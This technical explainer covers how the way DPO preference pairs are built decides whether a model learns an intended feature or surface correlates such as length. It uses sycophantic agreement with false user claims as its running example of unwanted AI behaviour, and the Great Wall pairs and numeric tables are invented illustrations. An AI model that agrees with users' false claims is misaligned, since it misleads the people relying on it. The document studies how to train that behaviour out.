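# How the construction of contrastive preference pairs determines which feature a model learns to avoid

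## Preference pairs, features and three ways to build a pair

A preference pair is a prompt to a language model and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs and use them late in training, once a model can write fluently and follow instructions, to make its output more like the chosen responses and less like the rejected ones. Comparisons are popular partly because they are easy to collect. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than an expert can write a good one.

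A trainer can also target a single bad habit by including an example of it in the rejected response and leaving it out of the chosen one. But the label records only which response was preferred, not why, and a trainer can't change one property of a response without changing its words. Changing an agreement to a disagreement at least replaces a "yes" with a "no", and it usually changes the length, tone and amount of explanation too. Which of these differences the model learns depends a good deal on how the trainer made the pairs.

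### The DPO loss

The older way to train on preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, and then train the language model to earn high scores without drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one loss function can do the work of both. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), is common among openly released models. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on post-training, lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among its recent users, though he regards it as a path to a solid model and not to the best one. The loss is

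$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_c)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_r)\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_\theta(y)=\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set of pairs $\mathcal{D}$. The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the word pieces that make up its text. The term $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model made before preference training.

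The fraction $\rho_\theta(y)$ is therefore a likelihood ratio. It equals 1 when training begins, so its logarithm starts at 0. The ratio rises above 1 if training has made the response $y$ more likely.

The margin is the difference between the two scaled log-ratios. The function $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, which can be read as the model's confidence that the chosen response is better. At the start the margin is 0, the confidence is one half and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss would fall by the same amount if the chosen response became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, so the loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less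 likely. Log-probabilities add up token by token, so long responses can change the margin more. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a common variant that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response.

The constant $\beta$ sets how far the model must move from the reference model to reach a given confidence. A confidence of 0.9 requires a margin of about 2.2. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must then be nine times what they were in the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, they must grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. This is less extreme than it sounds because the change can be spread over all the tokens of both responses. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference model.

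The formula comes from an old statistical model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between two hidden scores. Rafailov and colleagues started from the policy that best trades a high score $r(x,y)$ against distance from the reference model. Its probabilities are $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes them sum to one. Solving for the score gives

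$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's score from another's, leaving the margin. The two responses in a preference pair must answer the same prompt for this cancellation to work.

In each training step, a pair moves the parameters in the direction that raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)$, with a weight of $\beta\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the most weight. Any change that would raise both log-probabilities equally cancels in the subtraction, so the update depends only on what distinguishes the two responses.

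### Features, and which of them the trainer means

A feature is any property on which responses can differ, such as honesty, length or the use of bullet points. Researchers write features down in several ways. Curci and colleagues treat a feature as a yes-or-no property of a single response. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had a language model compare responses on 23 features and coded each comparison as −1, 0 or +1. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give every combination of prompt and response a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, and take the feature difference of a pair to be

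$$\Delta\phi=\phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r).$$

The intended feature is the property the trainer wants the model to avoid or adopt. A surface correlate is a property that correlates with the chosen or rejected label in the training pairs but is not what the trainer cares about. Most papers call it a "spurious" feature and contrast it with "causal" features or, in *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), "core" features. "Spurious" is slightly misleading, because annotators may really prefer long answers, for example, even though the trainer does not want the model's behaviour to depend on length. A trainer who wanted brevity would treat length as the intended feature, so the distinction depends on the trainer's purpose and cannot be determined from the text alone. A property is a surface correlate only if it differs in the same direction across many pairs, since the loss responds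 to any consistent difference.

Suppose a trainer's model tends to agree with users when they say something false, which is a form of sycophancy. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines sycophancy strictly, as agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false. It keeps only facts that a model judges correctly, because agreement on other facts may come from ignorance. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, apply a similar filter and separate sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement, where the user's claim is true, and from praise of the user, which can accompany a right answer as easily as a wrong one. The grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) do not count a courteous opening as sycophancy if the response goes on to correct the user. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026)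 uses a broader definition, which doesn't require the claim to be false and depends instead on whether support for the user compromises independent judgement. The narrow definition is easier to build pairs for, so the intended feature here is agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false. The trainer would like warmth, praise and genuine agreement to stay as they are.

### Three pairs for one prompt

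Suppose a user writes, "You can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon with the naked eye, right?" The claim is false. Here are three pairs a trainer might end up with.

| Origin of the pair | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit | "No, that's not right. The wall is thousands of kilometres long, but it is too narrow to see from the Moon with the naked eye." | "Yes, that's right. The wall is thousands of kilometres long, so you can see it from the Moon with the naked eye." |
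| Two samples from the model, ranked by a judge | "Great question! This is actually a popular myth. The Moon is about 384,000 km away, and the wall is only a few metres wide, so no one standing there could pick it out. Even from low orbit it is very hard to see, because its colour matches the ground around it." | "Yes! The Great Wall is so long that you can spot it from the Moon." |
| Two forum answers with votes | "Nope. The Apollo crews couldn't see it and neither could you. My dad taught astronomy and got this one every single year lol" (212 votes) | "I'm fairly sure it's true, it was in my school textbook. The wall is over 20,000 km long, which is about half the distance around the Earth, and a long object is easier to spot than a short one." (3 votes) |

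In a minimal-edit pair, one response is a lightly revised copy of the other. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, build the pair as $y_r=M(x)$ and $y_c=\text{Reviser}(x,y_r)$. The model $M$ answers, and a reviser, here a stronger model, improves the answer while changing as little as possible. The pair in the table still differs in more than agreement. The chosen response opens with "No", contains an extra negation, has "but" where the other has "so", mentions the wall's width and is three words longer. It is also true while the rejected response is false, and no edit can remove that difference, because agreeing with a false claim means asserting something false. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* avoids this problem by holding the reply fixed and changing whether the user's claim is true. That works for training a probe,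 a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, but the two examples then have different prompts, so they cannot form a preference pair. Revisers also add material. In a worked example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo corrects a count of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three, but also inserts a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

A self-generated pair consists of two responses sampled from the model being trained. A person, a reward model or another language model then picks the better one. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as the general pipeline. Because both responses come from the same model, they share many habits of vocabulary and layout, but they are sampled independently, so their content can differ in many ways. In the table, the chosen response is more than three times as long as the rejected one, gives a figure and two reasons, and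 uses the word "myth". It also begins by praising the user, so if the trainer hoped to reduce flattery as well as false agreement, this pair would encourage the flattery. We also don't know why the judge preferred the chosen response. It may have picked that response for its detail and given little weight to false agreement.

The forum answers are a naturally occurring pair, an existing comparison that the trainer did not build to isolate any particular feature. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset consists of such pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that each pair is two replies to the same Reddit post, with no guarantee that they are especially comparable. The answers in the table have different writers, so they also differ in spelling, confidence, humour and kind of evidence (one uses a family anecdote and the Apollo crews, the other a textbook and an argument from length). The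 chosen answer is the shorter one this time. Some causes of the vote count, such as which answer was posted first, may not be in the text.

### Mixed-source pairs

In a fourth kind of pair, the mixed-source pair, the chosen and rejected responses come from different authors or models. For the Great Wall prompt, the trainer might keep the model's own "Yes! The Great Wall is so long…" as the rejected response and ask a much stronger model for the chosen one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call this arrangement "Stronger Preferred": $y_r=M(x)$, $y_c=\text{Stronger}(x)$. It is easy to mistake for a self-generated pair because machines wrote both responses and one comes from the model in training. The usual term "on-policy" doesn't distinguish the two kinds, since Lambert glosses it as data in which some of the completions come from the model in training.

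Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, classify pairs more usefully, by where the responses come from and how the label is assigned. Two responses may share a source that is not the model in training, in which case the pair is neither self-generated nor mixed-source. When the sources differ, a judge can still compare the responses in each pair, or the trainer can fix the label in advance and always prefer the stronger source. The second policy takes little work, and developers use it at scale. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe 125,000 pairs in OLMo 3's training data in which Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. When the label is fixed, any habit that distinguishes the two sources also predicts which response is chosen. By Curci and colleagues' arithmetic,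 if the preferred source uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, someone who looks only at bullet points will identify the chosen response 75% of the time.

These categories sometimes overlap. Forum answers also have two authors, and so, strictly speaking, does an answer that another model has revised. But the reviser works from the first response, while the stronger author in a mixed-source pair writes without access to the weaker author's response.

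### Three meanings of "learned direction"

Researchers often talk about the direction in which training has moved a model, meaning a combination of features that the model now favours or avoids. They measure this direction in three places.

Feature weights are the most clearly defined of these senses. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues study an idealised model in which the probability of a response is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$, so every feature has its own weight in $\theta$. The learned direction is the change in the weights, $\tilde\theta=\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}$, and the DPO margin becomes $\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$. Suppose the only features are agreement with a false claim and length in words. The minimal-edit pair then has $\Delta\phi=(-1,+3)$, and the model can widen its margin by putting less weight on agreement, more weight on length, or both. Real language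 models have no such predefined list of features, so this sense applies mainly in theory.

The second place is the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer as it reads and writes. Researchers can run the same texts through the model before and after training and take the average change in activations. To interpret that change, they need reference directions for known behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues get theirs by averaging the activations on texts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on texts that do not. A single DPO comparison also has a direction of this sort. *MetaSteer* (2026) derives it for one next token after a shared prompt. The gap in log-probability between the preferred token and the other is linear in the model's final hidden state, so the comparison pushes that state along a fixed vector. For whole responses, this result is exact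 only at the point where the two responses first differ. In the minimal-edit pair, they differ at the first word, where the vector is the one that separates "No" from "Yes".

The third is behaviour on new prompts, which is what users see. Blank and colleagues ask a model 1,000 factual questions that it answers correctly, push back with 11 different challenges such as "That's wrong!", and record how often it switches to a wrong answer. Comparing that rate before and after training shows how much the behaviour changed, but not why. A model might stop agreeing with a false claim about the Great Wall because it now begins its replies with "No", and the trainer would find this out only by giving it a true claim.

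## What a set of pairs can and cannot tell a model

If every response is a list of feature values, DPO becomes a well-known statistical method, and we can calculate which features a set of pairs will strengthen. Moya and colleagues did this for the idealised model described above, in which every feature has its own weight. This model is called log-linear because the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant. The result depends on the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses, and on how strongly differences in one feature correlate with differences in another.

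### The weights that DPO settles on

For a log-linear model, the DPO loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, with the margin $m=\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$ given earlier. This is the loss of logistic regression, the standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The inputs are the feature differences $\Delta\phi$, and the weights are the parameter changes $\tilde\theta$ from the reference model. The outcome is always "yes" because each difference is the chosen response minus the rejected one. Unlike most logistic regressions, this one has no constant term.

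The features can be more complicated than length or honesty. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) codes each attribute as +1 or −1 and includes products of attributes as features, so that a combination such as "long and correct" has its own weight. The model is still linear in the feature differences.

Logistic regression has no general solution in the form of a formula, but an approximate one exists when the margins are small. The average gradient of the loss is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[(1-\sigma(m))\,\Delta\phi]$, and for small $m$ the factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is close to $\tfrac12-\tfrac{m}{4}$. Substituting this gives

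$$\nabla L\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta,\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi],\quad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

The vector $\mu$ contains the mean difference in each feature. The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the second moments. On its diagonal are the average squared differences, and off the diagonal are the cross terms, each the average product of the differences in two features. The weights stop moving when the gradient is zero, which happens at

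$$\tilde\theta^{\star}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

At the start of training $\tilde\theta$ is zero and only the first term of the gradient remains, so the first step changes every weight in proportion to the mean difference of its feature. Any feature that is more common in the chosen responses gains weight immediately, whether or not the trainer cares about it. In later steps, the matrix $\Sigma$ adjusts for overlap between features.

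The formula applies only if the reference model is log-linear in the same features and $\Sigma$ is invertible, so no feature difference may be an exact combination of the others. Moya and colleagues also assume that people's preferences would stay the same if only the surface features changed. The algebra doesn't use that assumption, but it is why they count any weight on a surface feature as a mistake.

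The most restrictive assumption is that margins are small. Replacing $\sigma(m)$ with a straight line causes an error of less than 0.02 for margins up to 1, but nearly 0.12 at a margin of 2. Moya and colleagues checked the effect of this assumption by running gradient descent on simulated pairs and recording the largest margin at each step. The final surface weights agreed with the formula when that margin stayed below 1, and were larger than predicted when it grew well past 1. In some of these cases, dividing by the average slope of $\sigma$ at the margins reached in training gave a better prediction. This correction changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction.

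### Mean bias and correlation leakage

With one intended feature and one surface feature, the solution is short enough to write out. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_s$ be their mean differences, $a$ and $b$ their second moments, and $c$ the cross term. Then

$$\tilde\theta_i=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{b\mu_i-c\mu_s}{ab-c^2},\qquad \tilde\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{a\mu_s-c\mu_i}{ab-c^2}.$$

The surface weight has two sources. The term $a\mu_s$ is mean bias, which arises when the chosen responses have more of the surface feature on average. The term $-c\mu_i$ is correlation leakage, which is present whenever differences in the surface feature correlate with differences in the intended one, even if $\mu_s$ is zero. Because of the minus sign, a positive correlation lowers the surface feature's weight, although the word "leakage" suggests that it would raise it.

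Moya and colleagues prove that if $\mu_s$ or $c$ is nonzero, the surface weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it vanishes only when the two terms cancel exactly. They do cancel in an important case, when the judge looks only at the intended feature and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. Long answers still win more often if correct answers tend to be long, so $\mu_s$ is positive. But when margins are small, $\mu_s$ is only as large as the overlap implies, $\mu_s=(c/a)\,\mu_i$, and the surface weight is zero. This is because logistic regression recovers the true weights, given enough data, when its model of the labels is right.

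A surface feature therefore gains lasting weight only if it helps to predict the label beyond what the intended feature already predicts. Length, for example, may help because judges favour long answers, or because the model represents the intended feature poorly and length is a useful extra clue to it. The second problem can occur even with a perfectly honest judge, because a language model measures length more easily than truth.

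### Four sets of pairs

In the examples below, the intended feature is correcting a user's false claim, the surface feature is length unless stated otherwise, and $\beta=2$. The numbers are invented for illustration. Each bracket gives the intended feature first.

| Set of pairs | Mean differences | Second moments | Cross term | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured length | (0.5, 0.4) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.2) |
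| Unrelated length | (0.5, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| Balanced length | (0.5, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0.67, −0.33) |
| Constant trace | (0.5, 0.1) | (1, 0.01) | 0.05 | (0, 10) |

The "favoured length" numbers can come from a hundred pairs in which one response corrects the user, the other agrees, and one of the two is longer. The chosen response corrects and is longer in 60 pairs, corrects and is shorter in 15, agrees and is longer in 10, and agrees and is shorter in 15. The correcting response wins 75 times and the longer one 70 times. If the judge had cared only about correction, the longer response would still have won about 62 times because the features overlap. The extra wins give length its weight of 0.2, half that of the intended feature.

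Typical margins in this example are about 1, at the edge of the range where the formula works well. Minimising the exact DPO loss on the same hundred pairs gives weights of 0.45 and 0.25 instead of 0.4 and 0.2.

Variation in a surface feature is harmless by itself. In the "unrelated length" pairs, length varies just as much from pair to pair, but it correlates with neither the label nor the correction, so the model gives it no weight.

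A careful trainer might produce the "balanced length" pairs by making chosen and rejected responses equally long on average. The model still learns to avoid length. Responses that correct are usually longer in these pairs, so a judge who cared only about correction would have picked the longer response more than half the time. The longer response is chosen only half the time, so length counts against a response when two responses correct equally well. To remove the effect, the trainer would also have to make length uncorrelated with correction.

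In the "constant trace" pairs, the surface feature is a small habit instead of length, and the chosen response always has exactly 0.1 more of it. The formula gives this habit all the weight and the intended feature none. Because the difference is the same in every pair, it acts as the constant term that DPO lacks. The outcome is always "chosen", so a constant is enough to predict it, and correction adds nothing to the prediction.

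A smaller trace does not change this. A trace of 0.05 would get a weight of 20, and its contribution to the margin would still be 2. A margin of 2 is outside the range where the approximation holds, so the example illustrates a risk and is not a prediction. The exact loss has no minimum here, because increasing the weight on the trace always lowers the loss a little further.

In practice, which feature the model relies on depends on how long training lasts. The first step changes the weight on the intended feature five times as much as the weight on the trace. Under the approximate gradient, the model then learns the intended feature first and loses it over a period more than a hundred times as long. Halving the trace makes this second phase four times longer. Small edits shrink surface differences, so they can delay the loss even when the remaining difference is perfectly consistent.

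### Why more of the same pairs does not help

Both $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are averages over the source of the pairs. Ten times as many pairs from the same source would give more precise estimates of these averages, and training would settle closer to the same weights, including the unwanted ones.

Moya and colleagues make this precise by dividing the model's shortfall on new data into an estimation error and a shift error. The estimation error falls roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The shift error comes from the difference between the training pairs and the new ones, and does not fall as pairs are added. In one simulation, they trained log-linear models on 200 to 50,000 pairs and tested them on pairs in which the surface feature had changed sign. With more data, accuracy on ordinary test pairs rose slightly, while accuracy on the changed pairs levelled off just below chance.

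A weight on a surface feature does little harm while the old correlation holds. In the "favoured length" example, the average margin is 0.56, and length contributes 0.16 of it. If the prompts change so that better answers tend to be shorter, with a mean length difference of −0.4 instead of 0.4, that contribution becomes −0.16 and the average margin drops to 0.24. The weights have not changed, so a test on held-out pairs from the original source would not have revealed the weakness.

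### Differences the pairs do not contain

Pairs also carry no information about a feature on which the two responses never differ. If both responses in every pair are equally warm, the gradient has no component along warmth, and the weight on warmth stays where it was in the reference model. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) proves the general condition for a related model of choice, which is that comparisons determine the weights if and only if the feature differences span the feature space. This means that every direction in that space is a combination of differences that occur in the data.

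If a feature never differs within a pair, the pairs provide no evidence about it. Such a feature is easy to confuse with the constant trace, which differs by the same amount in every pair, so that the pairs provide far too much evidence about it.

The spanning condition also fails when two features always differ together. If every user in the training set makes a false claim, as in the Great Wall example, then "agrees with a false claim" and "agrees with the user" have the same difference in every pair. Only the sum of their weights affects the loss, so the data cannot determine the individual weights. Gradient descent starting from the reference model would divide the sum equally if the two features have the same scale, and the model would also become less willing to agree with true claims. The trainer can separate the two features by adding pairs in which the user is right and the chosen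 response agrees.

All of this is exact only for log-linear models. In a neural network, many features share the same parameters, so training can change a model's warmth even if the two responses in every pair are equally warm.

### Tie training

If the problem comes from which pairs are in the data, adding different pairs may fix it. Moya and colleagues propose tie pairs, each made of two responses to the same prompt that are equally good but differ in surface features. The trainer picks the "chosen" response at random and adds the pair to the ordinary ones, without changing the DPO loss.

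Random labels on tied pairs reduce the model's weight on surface features on average. Suppose the model scores the longer response in a tie higher by a margin of 1. If the random label favours the longer response, the update is scaled by $\sigma(-1)$, or 0.27. If it favours the shorter one, the label contradicts the model's ranking and the update is scaled by 0.73. The average update therefore reduces the weight on length, and it becomes zero only when the model scores both responses equally. The intended features do not differ within the tie, so the update does not directly change their weights.

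Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture. Coin flips make the mean difference of the ties zero, so the mean for the whole mixture is $\alpha\mu$. The ties also add to the second moments of the surface features and to nothing else. Suppose each surface feature has second moment $\lambda_0$ in the ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ in the ties, with no cross terms among the surface features. Moya and colleagues then show that

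$$\frac{\lVert\tilde\theta_s\rVert\ \text{with ties}}{\lVert\tilde\theta_s\rVert\ \text{without ties}}\ \le\ \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

When three quarters of the pairs are ordinary and $\sigma^2/\lambda_0=5$, the right-hand side is $0.75/(0.75+1.25)=0.375$, so the surface weights shrink to at most three eighths of their former size. The proof also requires that adding ties not strengthen the combined effect of mean bias and leakage. This is true when the cross terms between intended and surface features are zero, and must be assumed otherwise.

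Applying this mixture to the "favoured length" pairs raises the intended feature's weight from 0.4 to about 0.47 and lowers length's weight from 0.2 to about 0.06. The intended feature gains because length now explains less of the label in its place. If the model left length out, the intended feature's weight would be 0.5. For the constant trace, ties with the same variance ratio raise the intended feature's weight from 0 to about 0.34 and lower the trace's weight from 10 to about 3.1.

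Real ties will rarely be exact. A small remaining difference in quality adds to the second moment of the intended feature and lowers its weight slightly. In Moya and colleagues' simulation of near-ties, the intended differences had a variance of 0.1 and the surface differences had a variance of 5. The surface weights still fell sharply, and the intended weights moved closer to the values they would have had after training on the intended features alone.

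### Tests on a neural network and a language model

Neural networks don't come with a list of features, so Moya and colleagues needed a test that works without one. They generated items with a hidden quality score, ten intended features and a set of surface features, then passed all the features through a fixed random network so that the trained model received only a scrambled mixture. They measured the spurious gap, which is accuracy on pairs where the surface features favour the better item minus accuracy on pairs where they favour the worse one. A model that didn't use the surface features would have a gap of about 0.

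Ordinary training gave a gap of about 0.7. Reversing the correlation between surface features and quality gave an accuracy of about 0.25, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and accuracy stayed near that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, the gap fell to about 0.45, which is still far from indifference, and accuracy under reversal rose to about 0.7. The ties made little visible difference in small training sets, where estimation error is still the main problem.

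The design made the model unusually likely to learn the surface features. Each intended feature was the quality score plus noise as large as the score, while one surface feature tracked quality with almost no noise. That surface feature therefore predicted the label better than the intended features did, and more data cannot help in that situation.

In the language-model test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, had to choose the better of two hotels. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined each hotel's quality. Seven other attributes, including street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on quality. But in the 5,000 ordinary training pairs, these attributes had a correlation of 0.99 with quality.

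Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality, one with the most favourable surface attributes and the other with the least favourable, and was labelled at random. A second mixture used weaker ties, in which the surface attributes followed the small remaining difference in quality. Ties made up 30% of both mixtures. The table gives accuracy when the correlation stays the same as in training, disappears or reverses.

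| Training pairs | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |
| With weaker ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |

The high-contrast ties recovered most of the lost accuracy without lowering accuracy on familiar pairs. The extra data alone cannot explain this, since the weaker ties added as many pairs but helped much less under reversal. In a separate series of runs, accuracy under reversal rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when half the data were ties, and the first 10% of ties accounted for about half of that gain.

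Oddly, the model trained with high-contrast ties did better with a reversed correlation than with none. This is probably because, under a reversed correlation, two hotels of similar quality also have similar surface attributes, so a small weight on those attributes rarely changes the decision. Without a correlation, two hotels of similar quality can have very different lobbies and street numbers, so even a small weight can change the decision.

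The formula also oversimplifies the ordinary model's failure. The hotel labels depended only on the intended attributes, so a model that could compute quality perfectly would not have needed the surface attributes. But the model had to infer quality from text in a single pass over the data, and with a correlation of 0.99, few pairs could separate the surface attributes from quality. The model may have stayed close to the direction of its first training steps, in which every feature with a nonzero mean difference gains weight.

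### Which ties to use

A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between its two responses. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues calculate the average push from a tie with margin $m$ and surface difference $d$ as $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\tanh(m/2)\,d$, which is zero at $m=0$ and levels off when $m$ is large. Some ties can increase the overall reliance on surface features, because when those features overlap, reducing the weight on one can increase the weight on another.

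Their simplest selection rule is to train once on the ordinary pairs, measure the margin the resulting model gives each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. On a version of the hotel task with 500 ties, ties selected this way gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for ties picked at random.

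They also tried the rule on real text, using pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safer and less safe answers. They inserted varying numbers of one emoji, so that the safe answer usually had more of them than the other answer in training and fewer in testing. Each tie paired a safe answer with a copy of itself without emojis. Accuracy under this reversal was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones, a much smaller improvement than on the hotels.

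### Can a trainer build ties without knowing the correlate?

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the correlation themselves and then built ties to counter it. A trainer with real data might not suspect that street numbers or emojis matter. If she did, she might be able to remove the correlation directly.

Moya and colleagues reply that the mechanism must be tested in a controlled setting, because intended and surface features are entangled in real preference data and no one can tell which the model has used. They also argue that the method does not require knowing the correlate. A trainer who suspects certain correlates, such as length, style and formatting, can vary each of them while keeping the content the same. A trainer who has no suspected correlates can build tie-like pairs by combining responses across prompts, which changes many surface features at once. They acknowledge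 that constructing ties automatically is an open problem and that the method still needs tests on natural preference data.

The theory supports part of this reply. A tie reduces reliance on whatever differs between its two responses, whether or not anyone has noticed the difference. But someone must still decide that the responses are equally good. A judge who favors long answers will rate a long, slightly wrong answer equal to a short, correct one, and labeling that pair by coin flip reduces the weight on correctness too. The experiments avoided this problem because the hotel formula gave each option's true quality, and deleting an emoji does not change how safe an answer is.

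Results from more natural tasks also call for caution. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation. They avoided this decline with two variants of DPO that treat a tie as a separate outcome and train the margin on tied pairs toward zero. Ties also kept the trained models closer to the reference model, even under ordinary DPO. Two translations can be equally good overall because one is more accurate and the other more fluent, and training on such pairs would weaken the model's preference for accuracy and fluency as well as for surface features. This may be why performance fell, but the experiments were not designed to remove a surface correlate, so they do not directly test tie training for that purpose.

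### Other training methods

The formula applies to the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as to DPO. Moya and colleagues point out that these reward models minimise the same loss, with $\beta=1$ and reference weights of zero, so mean bias and leakage affect them in the same way.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares DPO with two methods that don't use pairs. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single responses marked as good or bad. The study used synthetic tasks in mathematical reasoning, instruction-following with constraints, and answering questions from a document, with the degree of spurious correlation set at 10% or 90%. Accuracy was often, but not always, lower at 90%, and no method was the most robust on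 every task. The strength of a correlation in the training data therefore isn't enough to predict how much accuracy a model will lose. One possible reason, based on the log-linear formula, is that a surface feature can be very common among the good responses and still add little to what the intended feature already predicts.

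## Minimal-edit pairs

A trainer who wants to keep surface correlates out of the data can create the second response in each pair by changing the first as little as possible. The pair then teaches only the intended feature if three premises are true: DPO learns only from what differs between the two responses, fewer differences leave fewer properties that could explain the label, and an edit changes only the property that the editor means to change.

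D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made this argument for preference training in August 2024. They describe a credit assignment problem with ordinary pairs, because the two responses differ in many ways and the label doesn't identify which difference led to it. They also built pairs to test the idea.

### Contrastive revisions

The reviser procedure described earlier is Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), developed by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. They prompt the reviser to act as a teacher who makes a student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging with minimal changes, and copies everything that needs no correction. A single revision may therefore improve all three qualities, so these pairs do not isolate one behaviour. They also discarded revisions that changed the answer's length too much, which mostly happened when the reviser misunderstood its instructions.

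The comparison covered four datasets built on the same 32,000 prompts. The model being trained was Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4 Turbo acted as reviser, judge and stronger author. After filtering, each dataset had between 29,000 and 32,000 pairs. Token overlap is the number of tokens that appear in both responses divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one response into the other.

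| Dataset | Chosen | Rejected | Token overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions (CLAIR) | GPT-4 Turbo's revision | Llama's answer | 43.11% | 1,108 |
| Judged self-generated pairs | Better of two Llama answers | The other answer | 39.06% | 1,258 |
| Judged answers from other models | Better of two answers | The other answer | 18.05% | 1,203 |
| Unrevised stronger answers | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24.35% | 1,607 |

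Pairs made by revision are the most similar by both measures, but two independent answers from the same model are nearly as similar. The revisions are also larger than the name "minimal-edit" suggests. The edited Great Wall pair has a whole-word overlap of about 62%, and the average revision differs from its original by more than a thousand character changes.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the trained models on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. They used DPO and several other objectives, including two of their own, which they call Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). With $r_c$ and $r_r$ for the scaled log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the losses are

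$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(r_c)+\sigma(r_r),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma(r_c)-\sigma(r_c-r_r).$$

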